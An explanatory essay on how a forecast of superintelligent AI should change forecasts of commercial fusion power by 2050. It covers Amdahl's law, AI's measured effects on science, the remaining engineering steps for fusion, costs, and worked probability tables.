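Anthropic's economists applied similar reasoning to actual science in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). They classified about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI, Claude, and built an economic model of research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in this model, if AI could do every step that isn't physical, scientific output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Amdahl's law alone would limit the increase in these laboratory sciences to 2.5 times. The economists' figure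 may be higher because they held the research budget constant, which lets money saved on desk work pay for more experiments.

A laboratory can also triple its output by running three experiments side by side without finishing any of them sooner. For a forecast with a deadline, such as Ruth's, the time each step takes matters more than the number of projects under way.

Some of the slow steps are social rather than physical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace. In their example from medicine, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Two of the three made an earlier version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI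 as Normal Technology*, which argued that people adopt AI in safety-critical work decades after its invention.

Kapoor and colleagues think that anyone who names a bottleneck, such as drug testing, should also ask whether it could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation or a different kind of regulator. Forecasters who cite Amdahl's law often skip this question. They start from how long the slow steps take today and assume those steps will take just as long in a world with superintelligent AI.

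### Robots, factories and the physical steps

People who expect rapid change reply that AI would also do physical work. It could shorten the 17 years too, by running robots that build laboratories and plants around the clock and by designing factories to make more robots.

How much the 17 years shrink depends on how they are spent. Suppose that in the invented programme they consist of 10 years of construction, 5 years of endurance tests, in which engineers run the machine to see what wears out, and 2 years of waiting for permits. The table adds one improvement at a time.

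| What has become faster | Analysis and design | Construction | Endurance tests | Permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 25 years |
| Analysis, 100 times | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17.1 |
| Construction too, 5 times | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9.1 |
| Permits too, 4 times | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

Robots that build five times as fast save eight years, slightly more than the superhuman designer did. Most of the remaining time is then spent waiting. Robots can take over work, but they can't put five years of wear on a metal part in a week. Engineers sometimes shorten the wait by testing parts under harsher conditions than those in normal use, but they need to know that a short, harsh test causes the same damage as a long, mild one, and finding that out can take years.

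Better design could also remove steps. If the ten years of construction cover both a prototype and a full plant, and AI simulations are reliable enough to skip the prototype, the programme might save five years without any robots. It might even choose a different kind of plant that is quicker to build. Amdahl's law can't account for these changes because it assumes a fixed list of steps.

The reply about robots is stronger than sceptics often allow, but it needs an estimate for each technology, and hardly anyone has made one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits the usual argument for rapid change into two claims: that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, and that enough of these AIs could build almost anything within a few years. Epoch AI considers the first claim quite plausible, but thinks that people have worked hard on it and mostly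 neglected the second. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects technologies such as "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts inventing. Forecasts of economic growth don't provide estimates for individual technologies, since an economy a hundred times larger might still lack a particular invention.

The group proposes a three-step procedure. A researcher first defines one technology precisely, then states what the AI can do, including how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI could name only one public example, Damon Binder's design of a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

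Binder's result shows that physical growth can be fast, at least for a product that is small, simple and easy to repeat. But it assumes that the robots already exist in large numbers, and building the first of them in today's factories would take time before any rapid doubling could start. The same limit applies to another argument for fast physical growth, based on the fact that fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI accepts that this proves rapid physical doubling is possible, but considers it weak evidence about what AI will do.

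People may not be able to predict what a superintelligent AI would build, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI therefore studies a weaker AI first. If a billion AIs that only match top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Failure by the weaker AIs wouldn't show that a superintelligence would also fail.

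People have sometimes correctly worked out what was possible long before it was done. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it picked its examples to make this point and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. Tsiolkovsky also got the physics right without predicting when a rocket would reach space, and a forecaster like Ruth needs to predict timing.

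### What AI had done for science by late 2026

Today's AI is a limited guide to superintelligence, but it shows which parts of research speed up first. Mathematics is far ahead. By September 2026, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

AI is also getting better at heavy calculation. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the science writer von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from theoretical physics, his former field. The task was to calculate, to extremely high precision, how particles scatter in a simplified theory. He chose it because the difficulty lay in the amount of computation, whereas the difficulty of finding a new mathematical idea is hard to judge until someone has it. Claude met the challenge about a month later.

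Neither achievement needed a laboratory. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts mathematicians, who can check a proof against formal rules, with biologists, who must make a protein and test it in a living system to learn whether a prediction about it was right. If one in ten of an AI's protein designs works, a laboratory must still make and test them to find out which ones do. An AI that produces a thousand times as many designs would therefore mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

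In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments, over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Hall, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

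These are the scientists' own estimates, and the sample may overrepresent keen AI users because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. But enthusiasm for AI would not obviously lead people to complain about a growing backlog. The answers fit Amdahl's law well, because when scientists can generate hypotheses faster, testing them takes up a larger share of the work.

Scientists also use AI more for writing than for gathering data or physical work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) gives a breakdown from the Anthropic study, in which writing and communication take 16% of research time but account for 32% of research sessions in the ordinary version of Claude. Gathering data takes almost 29% of research time but accounts for under 12% of sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude at all for the 20% of tasks that AI seemed least able to do, which included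 most of the physical ones.

AI's own abilities can also limit the effect. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Schwartz built a set of tools for exact calculation with Claude, which then found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until he brought in specialists who knew which questions mattered. A superintelligent AI would by definition be much better at choosing questions, so this limit should matter less to Ruth than the time an experiment takes.

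Scientists' expectations are much higher than the measured gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the result came from 250 people imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. It is weak evidence of how much sooner the discovery would come, especially in fields where testing is slow. Anthropic's model gives more cautious figures for the AI of 2026. Radar Digital reports its estimate that widespread use would multiply output by 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. Nobody has yet observed gains as large as these modeled ones across a whole field.

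The backlogs may not last, because a laboratory with a thousand untested ideas has a strong reason to buy machines that test them. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated physical laboratories still mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

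### Which forecasts should rise most

Rearranging the law of total probability shows how much a high AI forecast should raise a forecast for some other technology X. Ruth can start from her forecast for futures without superintelligent AI and add the difference AI makes, multiplied by the chance that it arrives:

P(X) = P(X|not A) + P(A) × [P(X|A) − P(X|not A)]

If a forecaster gives superintelligent AI a 70% chance and thinks it would raise some technology's chances by 50 percentage points, her overall forecast for that technology should be 35 points higher than her forecast for a world without superintelligent AI. If she thinks it would raise them by only 10 points, the difference should be 7 points.

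The size of the difference depends mostly on what has to happen after someone has a good idea.

| Field | What advanced AI could do quickly | What would still take time | Likely effect of a high AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Find a proof and check it | Little, beyond people coming to understand the proof | Very large |
| Software | Write, test and correct the program | Persuading organisations to adopt it | Very large for writing it, smaller for its use |
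| Drugs | Propose and screen candidates | Making them, trials in people, approval | Large, but delayed |
| Large power plants | Design and simulate the plant | Construction, endurance tests, permits, finance | Smallest, unless physical work speeds up too |

Mathematics and software also have the advantage that failed attempts waste almost no time or money. An AI can try a million proofs and keep one, or run a program, find the fault and try again within seconds. A company that spends several billion dollars on a power plant gets one attempt and may wait years to learn what went wrong.

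The effect of superintelligent AI is measured against futures in which it doesn't arrive, and those futures still have AI at least as good as that of 2026. If weaker AI would solve a mathematical problem by 2050 anyway, superintelligence can't raise the chance of a solution by then very much. It raises the chance most for problems that are too hard for weaker AI but need little physical work.

AI's effect could also vary within a field. A doctor can see within days or weeks whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, but a drug meant to prevent dementia may need years of trials, however well it is designed. In energy, a factory can make solar panels by the million and use what it learns from each batch to improve the next, as Binder's robot economy would. The builders of a large power plant have far fewer chances to learn. A forecaster who expects superintelligent AI by 2040 therefore has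 good reason to expect very cheap solar power by 2050, and a weaker reason to expect a new kind of large power plant by then.

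## Fusion power step by step, and where AI could help

Whether Ruth's jump from 5% to 40% is reasonable depends on what kind of work fusion power still needs. Physicists have been trying to produce it for about seventy years. A superintelligent AI might solve some of the remaining problems with a few weeks of calculation, but others require testing steel for years to see whether it cracks.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse far more readily than any other fuel. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel usually has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. A tokamak uses powerful magnets to hold the hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Laser fusion compresses a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. In both cases, about 80% of the energy comes out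 as fast neutrons. A surrounding layer called the blanket has to absorb them and turn their energy into heat.

### Confining and controlling the plasma

Tokamaks can now hold a plasma for more than 20 minutes. *The future of fusion* (Heilprin, 2025) reports that the French tokamak WEST kept one going for 1,337 seconds in February 2025, a few weeks after China's EAST reached 1,066. But neither machine was burning tritium. JET set the tokamak record for fusion energy with a burn that lasted only six seconds. A power plant would have to sustain an intense burn for months. It would also need a plasma that mostly heats itself, which no tokamak has yet produced.

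Progress is steady but uneven. World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) describes a British tokamak that reached its highest plasma pressure so far and overcame instabilities that a commercial plant would need to avoid. The Canadian company General Fusion, which uses a different design, announced in October 2026 that it had heated plasma to about 12 million degrees. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) points out that this "world first" doesn't mean a power plant is only a few years away. Most designs need a plasma about ten times hotter.

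Some of the delay comes from a lack of understanding. Physicists have known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds heat much better once the heating power passes a threshold, but they couldn't reliably predict that threshold. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a team at the Swiss university EPFL has published a model that reliably predicts it. A much more capable AI could save a lot of time on problems like this one, which occupied physicists for four decades. Plasma physics probably involves more thinking than any other step toward a power plant, though physicists must still test each prediction on a real machine.

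### Net energy

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US laser laboratory, is the only place that has achieved fuel gain. Its record shot, in April 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2.1 megajoules of laser light, but was still far from producing net electricity. John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, calculates the full shortfall in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026).

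| | JET, late 2023 | NIF, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy released | 69.3 megajoules over 6 seconds | 8.6 megajoules in one shot |
| Ratio to the energy delivered to the fuel | 0.33 | about 4 |
| Electricity it could have made, as a share of electricity used | about 1/70 | about 1/80 |

NIF is about twelve times better than JET by the usual measure of fuel gain, but the two are about equally far from breaking even on electricity. Both are research machines that weren't designed to save electricity, so a purpose-built plant would start from a better position. A laser fusion plant would also need far more frequent shots and much cheaper fuel. Holdren notes that NIF is lucky to fire two shots a day, while a power plant would need about ten a second, over 400,000 times as many. The fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and a plant would need them for a few cents.

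NIF's results also show that a good design isn't enough by itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that the record shot repeated a target design that had produced only 5 megajoules on an earlier attempt. It credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes the next big improvement, a project to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules and the fusion yield above 30 megajoules. The project needs only "modest upgrades" that use existing designs and suppliers, but the upgraded laser won't operate until 2032 even if the money arrives on time. Meanwhile, damage to the optics has forced the laboratory to run the laser below full energy.

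SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts, is the next real test of net energy in a tokamak. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, wrote in August that the machine would start "in coming months". Its designers aim for ten times as much fusion energy as the heat they put in, so they could fall far short and still pass breakeven. Shankland works for the company, but his argument is plausible. Reviewers had worried most about the new superconducting magnets, and 13 of the main ones have now passed their tests.

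ITER, the much larger international tokamak in southern France, should eventually produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, as heat rather than electricity. The partners originally expected a first plasma in 2016, but under a schedule that ITER's managers rewrote in 2024, research operations start in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Part of the delay came from badly fitting sections and cracked cooling pipes, which engineers had to remove and repair. Assembly is now going well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core almost six months ahead of the new schedule. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they lowered the seventh, which weighs about 1,400 tonnes, into place in late November with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side.

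### What AI has done for fusion so far

AI has helped most with plasma control. In 2022 DeepMind and EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center published an experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Engineers normally build separate controllers for the plasma's position, shape and current. The team instead trained a single neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then ran it on TCV. The network read about 90 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two plasmas in the chamber at once.

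In 2024, a Princeton-led group used AI to avoid tearing instabilities in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. In these instabilities, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can let the plasma escape. A neural network trained on past DIII-D runs predicted tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which is ample time for a computer to respond, and a controller adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low. However, a new kind of machine would have no past runs on which to train such a network.

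Work published in 2025 extended AI's role in simulation and design:

- **Predicting results.** Livermore scientists described a model that combined simulations with data from earlier shots. Before NIF's first successful ignition in December 2022, it had given that shot a better than 70% chance of success.
- **Designing parts.** Commonwealth and two US national laboratories trained a network to find which parts of SPARC's inner wall are shaded from the plasma's heat. It cut a calculation of about 30 minutes to a few milliseconds.
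- **Planning experiments.** Google DeepMind began working with Commonwealth on a fast plasma simulator, so that operators can try out huge numbers of virtual SPARC pulses before they run real ones.

These are impressive gains in control quality and calculation speed, but they don't show by how many years AI will shorten a fusion programme. Most of them also depended on a good simulator or data from many past plasma experiments. In 2026 Google DeepMind foresaw difficulties with JET's raw data, which suggests that even decades of experiments may not provide usable training data. There is far less data about how materials and fuel systems behave inside a working fusion plant, because nobody has built one.

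### Materials that survive and fuel that renews itself

The fast neutrons that carry most of the energy also damage the machine. They knock atoms out of place and create gas bubbles inside metals, which makes the metals swell and become brittle. They also make steel and most other metals intensely radioactive, so robots would have to do much of the maintenance. Holdren warns that plants may need new parts so often that they lose money.

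Researchers can test small samples in fission reactors, but the neutrons there mostly have less energy and cause a different mix of damage. IFMIF-DONES, a purpose-built neutron source near Granada in Spain, should provide more realistic tests in the 2030s. AI could propose better alloys and choose the most informative samples to test. It could also help design a plant whose inner wall is quick to replace and so doesn't have to last as long. But testing takes most of the time, and engineers can't start the most realistic tests until the equipment is built.

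Tritium, the rarer half of the fuel, barely exists in nature, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms, so plants must make their own. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, which can make a new tritium atom if it hits lithium in the blanket. But some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add lead or beryllium, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when one hits them.

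A plant that made 1.05 tritium atoms for every atom it burned would gain about 2.8 kilograms of tritium a year per gigawatt of fusion power. About 5.5% of stored tritium decays each year, so small leaks and losses could determine whether a plant has enough spare fuel to start the next one.

No fusion machine has yet bred its own tritium fuel. In November 2026, Britain's STEP programme was still seeking partners to develop its blanket and fuel systems (nuclear-news, *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined a British research programme on breeding tritium in July (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026). AI can calculate where the neutrons will go, but people already do that fairly well. They know much less about how much tritium will soak into the pipes and walls, and will learn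 that mainly from tests.

### Building and licensing a plant

Some companies have started building before they have solved these problems. Helion's Orion plant in Washington State already has an assembly building and offices. In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest single order of superconducting tape, to speed up development of its ARC power plants. Pacific Fusion broke ground in August on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico, according to NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency.

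Construction itself will probably take years. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collected assumptions from 56 sources on fusion costs and used typical construction times of eight years for a first magnetic fusion plant and about six for later ones. These times are assumptions about plants that don't exist, and large nuclear projects often run late.

Licensing looks like less of an obstacle than many people suppose, at least in the United States. Federal rules put fusion machines in the same category as particle accelerators, not nuclear reactors, so Helion got its two radiation licences from Washington State's health department, in June 2026 (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*). Europe is further behind. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that the European Commission wants a full set of rules,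 industrial policy and funding in place by 2034, which is not a target date for electricity.

### When fusion might supply a grid

The companies' dates deserve some scepticism. The table compares earlier targets with the position in late 2026.

| Project | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion's Polaris prototype | Net electricity as early as 2024 | The goal is now only to demonstrate some electricity from fusion |
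| Helion's Orion plant | Electricity by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Commonwealth's SPARC | Running in 2025 | Nearing completion |
| Commonwealth's ARC plant | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| ITER | First plasma in 2016 | Research operations in 2034 |

The details about Helion come from Neuhauser (2026), *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. The company has a more basic problem than delay, because two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether its approach can work at all. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is on the pessimistic side about fusion generally. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than past experience suggests. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Helion publishes much less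 than its rivals. Commonwealth, by contrast, has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, according to Proctor (2026), *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*.

Independent estimates are mostly much later than the companies' targets. Holdren wrote that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. Böhnlein and colleagues, energy economists based in Berlin, think fusion plants are unlikely to operate "in the next decades". The GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar, which draws on 2,100 scientists across many fields, predicted in 2024 that small pilot plants would begin to come online in about 25 years. Yet Heilprin's summary of the same report also says compact reactors may deliver commercial power as early as the 2030s, which is consistent with the pilot plant prediction only if "may" means fairly unlikely.

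None of these estimates comes from a poll of fusion specialists, and each has weaknesses. Holdren says he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017. The Berlin economists urge governments to concentrate on renewables instead. A bet against fusion by 2050 only requires a probability below 50%, so Ruth's 5% is much more pessimistic than Holdren's words imply. The estimates don't account for superintelligent AI, so they are more useful for checking Ruth's forecast for futures without it.

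### Whether the price can compete

Böhnlein and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each type of plant to estimate the average price at which it would cover its lifetime costs. For magnetic fusion the median was $207 per megawatt-hour for a first plant and $115 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. The second figure depends on how quickly builders learn. Engineers usually assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage, x, each time the number of plants doubles:

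cost of plant n = cost of the first plant × (1 − x)ᵈ, where n = 2ᵈ

The studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected imply that the construction cost of magnetic fusion plants would fall by about 19.5% each time the number built doubles, and so would halve by about the ninth plant. Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy*, expect much slower learning and think today's main designs are unlikely to become competitive. They reason that the plants would be large, very complex and partly custom-built, and that the cost of such technologies has rarely fallen quickly. According to a summary in Live in the Future, their range is 2–8% per doubling, with a median of 5%, at which halving the cost would take more than 11,000 plants.

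Solar power is already far cheaper. Live in the Future cites a BloombergNEF estimate of $39 per megawatt-hour for 2026. Solar panels don't work at night, so a fairer comparison includes storage. The site cites a projection that solar with storage will cost less than $50 per megawatt-hour by 2035. Electricity from the tenth fusion plant would still cost more than twice as much, even before adjusting for inflation since 2018. Fusion could find customers where land or sunlight is scarce, but that is a smaller market.

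AI could reduce the cost of fusion partly by speeding up construction. If a builder borrows at 7% and spends the money evenly over eight years, interest adds roughly 28% to the cost. Building in two years would cut the interest to about 7% and the total cost by about a sixth. Robots that replaced expensive labour would save more, but they could also make and install solar panels, which could make solar power cheaper too.

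### Money from AI companies

AI could also help fusion financially, because AI companies need electricity and have money to spend on it. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's Orion plant. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from the first ARC plant, and the chipmaker Nvidia invested in Commonwealth the same year. *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (Tech Times, 2026) describes Helion as backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The $465 million funding round later grew to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

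Investment in the fusion industry is large for the field but small for a new energy industry. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, or about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised, which implies an industry total of about $13 billion. The European Union's share of the cost of ITER alone could reach €25.8 billion, according to Feore.

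An agreement to buy power helps a company to borrow, but it doesn't fund research, because the customer normally pays only when the electricity arrives. Investment does fund research, and more of it lets companies build several prototypes at once instead of waiting for each one to succeed. But the money could also go to a design that will never work, which is one of Holdren's main complaints about the current enthusiasm.

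AI companies are buying electricity now, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Their spending is therefore a reason for Ruth to raise both her forecast for fusion with superintelligence and her forecast without it, so it does little to explain a large gap between the two.

### How much time a much more capable AI could save

The next table gives rough guesses at how many years each step would take from the end of 2026. They are judgements informed by the evidence above, not the output of a model. The last two columns assume that a superintelligent AI is available from the start.

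| Step | What takes most of the time | Without much better AI | With it: optimistic view | With it: sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled plasma and net energy | Thinking and testing | 8 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Durable materials | Testing | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Tritium breeding | Testing | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Licensing | Official review | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Building the first plant | Construction | 8 | 2 | 7 |
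| Reaching a price that pays | Building more plants | 10 | 3 | 10, or never |

Engineers can work on plasma, materials and tritium at the same time, so the slowest of the three determines when licensing and construction can start. On these guesses, a first plant takes 21 years without much better AI, 18 years on the sceptical view of how much AI would help, and 6.5 years on the optimistic view. Making fusion a business takes another 10 years without the AI and 3 on the optimistic view.

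An optimist expects the AI to find shortcuts such as the easily replaced inner wall, learn more from each test and run factories that make the parts in months. A sceptic replies that the biggest delays at NIF and ITER came from making and repairing things, and that even the modest NIF upgrade takes six years although its design already exists. The sceptic also doubts that any design can beat solar power on price.

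Better thinking alone might not save any time. If AI cut the plasma work from eight years to two and changed nothing else, the first plant would still take 21 years, because the materials would still take 12. This is Amdahl's law again, in a harsher form, because the plasma work wasn't what determined the total time. Companies such as Commonwealth hope to avoid the wait for materials by building early and replacing worn parts. If that works for both materials and tritium, the same speedup in plasma work would cut the total from 17 years to 11.

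The optimist seems closer to the truth about plasma physics, where AI already works well and simulators are improving. The sceptic has the better argument about price, since superintelligent AI would help fusion's competitors too. Materials, tritium and construction are harder to judge because they depend on how soon AI controls large numbers of capable robots. A reasonable middle guess is that superintelligent AI would roughly halve the time to a first plant, to about ten years, but would do less to make fusion profitable.

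## When a high AI forecast and a low fusion forecast can both be right

If superintelligent AI would roughly halve the time to a first fusion plant, the chance of fusion depends heavily on the year the AI arrives. Ruth's 70% covers every arrival by 2050, so it combines futures in which the AI has twenty years to work on fusion with futures in which it has a few months. She needs to separate them before she can give a sensible chance of fusion "given superintelligent AI".

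### A calculation with dates

Suppose Ruth divides her 70% among three periods and gives commercial fusion a separate chance in each. The inputs in this table are invented.

| When superintelligent AI arrives | Chance of this | Chance of commercial fusion by 2050 in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | 60% | 12 points |
| 2035 to 2045 | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
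| 2045 to 2050 | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Not by 2050 | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **25%** |

By the law of total probability, Ruth's forecast for fusion should be 25%, not 5%. If superintelligent AI arrives, the chance of fusion is 22 in 70, or about 31%. That is below the 40% she gave before she thought about dates, mainly because in some of those futures the AI arrives too late to help.

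The pattern fits the rough engineering timetable, which puts the first fusion plant around 2047 and a profitable fusion business around 2057 if AI doesn't get much better. If superintelligent AI halved the remaining time when it arrived, an arrival in 2035 would bring the business forward to about 2046. An arrival in 2040 would just meet the deadline, and one in 2045 would miss it by about a year. Halving the last stage as well is generous, so Ruth's 60% for the earliest arrivals is somewhat optimistic.

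Ruth gives fusion a lower chance if the AI arrives in the late 2040s than if it never arrives, which looks odd. She could argue that investors who saw superintelligence coming would stop paying for reactors and wait for it to design a better one. Without a reason like this, she should raise the late-2040s figure from 5% to at least 10%, which would bring the total to 26%.

### What it takes to get down to 5%

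The total depends mostly on what happens if the AI arrives before 2045. Varying the 60% from 20% to 90% moves the total from 17% to 31%, and varying the 30% for the middle period from 10% to 60% moves it from 19% to 34%. Moving 10 points of the probability of the AI's arrival from "before 2035" to "2045 to 2050" lowers the total by 5.5 points.

Ruth's total depends partly on the 10% chance she gives fusion in futures without superintelligent AI, and some people would put that chance much higher. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told a G20 session to avoid "the fallacy that the past is prologue" (IANS, *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s*, 2026). *Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert estimates of the time to commercial fusion have fallen from over fifty years in the early 2000s to about twenty. If Ruth gave fusion a 40% chance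 without superintelligent AI, her total would rise to 34%.

If she keeps the 10% chance of fusion without superintelligent AI, the 30% of futures without it account for 3 of the 5 percentage points in her fusion forecast. That leaves 2 points for the 70% of futures with superintelligent AI, or an average chance of 2.9% in them. She would have to believe that superintelligent AI makes fusion less than a third as likely. To keep her 5% forecast, she almost certainly has to put the chance of fusion without superintelligent AI below 10%.

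The next table shows three sets of beliefs that do add up to 5%. Each cell gives the chance of that arrival date, followed by the chance of fusion given that date.

| Ruth's view | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2045 | 2045 to 2050 | Not by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion is very hard, even for a superintelligence | 20%, 12% | 30%, 6% | 20%, 1% | 30%, 2% |
| The AI will arrive only just before 2050 | 0% | 0% | 70%, 5% | 30%, 5% |
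| Some of both | 5%, 30% | 15%, 10% | 50%, 2.5% | 30%, 2.5% |

None of these views is absurd, and the mixed one is probably the easiest to defend. But each commits Ruth to claims that we can compare with her other beliefs. The same is true of the specific reasons people give for doubting that superintelligent AI would lead to fusion.

### The AI arrives too late

Superintelligent AI might arrive too late to help with fusion by 2050. This is the best reason for a low fusion forecast, and the easiest to check. To give this reason, Ruth would have to think superintelligent AI is likely by 2050 but very unlikely by 2040, and few forecasters with high AI forecasts seem to believe that. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave November 2030 as their median date for the first general AI system. They also expected superintelligence to follow a weaker form of AGI by about 28 months. Someone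 who shares those views can't say that the AI will come too late to help by 2050.

Later AI forecasts are easier to reconcile with a low fusion forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several methods and finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while a large expert survey has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. If Ruth adopted 2047 as her median for AGI, she could give superintelligence at most a 50% chance of arriving by that year. Her 70% forecast for 2050 would then require at least a 20% chance that it arrives in the following three years. That is coherent but oddly precise for a forecast so far ahead.

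Expecting the AI to arrive late also justifies a low fusion forecast only for dates up to the deadline or soon after it. If Ruth expects the AI in 2048 and thinks it would help fusion a lot, she should give fusion a much higher chance by 2065 than by 2050. If she gives it only 8% by 2065, the AI's late arrival isn't her main reason for doubting fusion.

### Something cheaper makes fusion pointless

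Ruth might expect superintelligent AI to make solar power and batteries so cheap that nobody wants a reactor. Her pessimism about fusion's cost has good support. Lingxi Tang, whose team expects fusion costs to fall slowly, argues in *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (The Straits Times, 2026) that countries should treat fusion as development research, not as something to buy in 2040. However, the team limits its conclusion to today's dominant designs and makes an exception for designs "with different characteristics". A superintelligent AI should excel at finding such a design.

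Investors seem doubtful too. Spitzer and colleagues estimated how much money fusion would save the European energy system if it succeeded, then compared the savings with what governments and companies are investing:

implied chance of success = investment / value if it succeeds

They estimate fusion investment in Europe by 2035 at €42 billion, adjusted for the timing of the payments. If success were worth €420 billion, that investment would imply a 10% chance of success. The implied chance was below 20% in most of their scenarios. This forecast is inferred from spending instead of stated beliefs. It is probably too low, because a company that builds fusion plants would keep only part of what it saves everyone else, so it would invest less than the full savings justify. The lead author works for Marvel Fusion, a fusion company.

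Ruth must then predict the cheap energy. If she expects it to come from the robot-built solar power that Epoch AI cites, she should expect energy use to soar, because doubling capacity every month for a year would multiply it about 4,000 times. She should also expect low electricity prices and consider fusion shares a poor investment.

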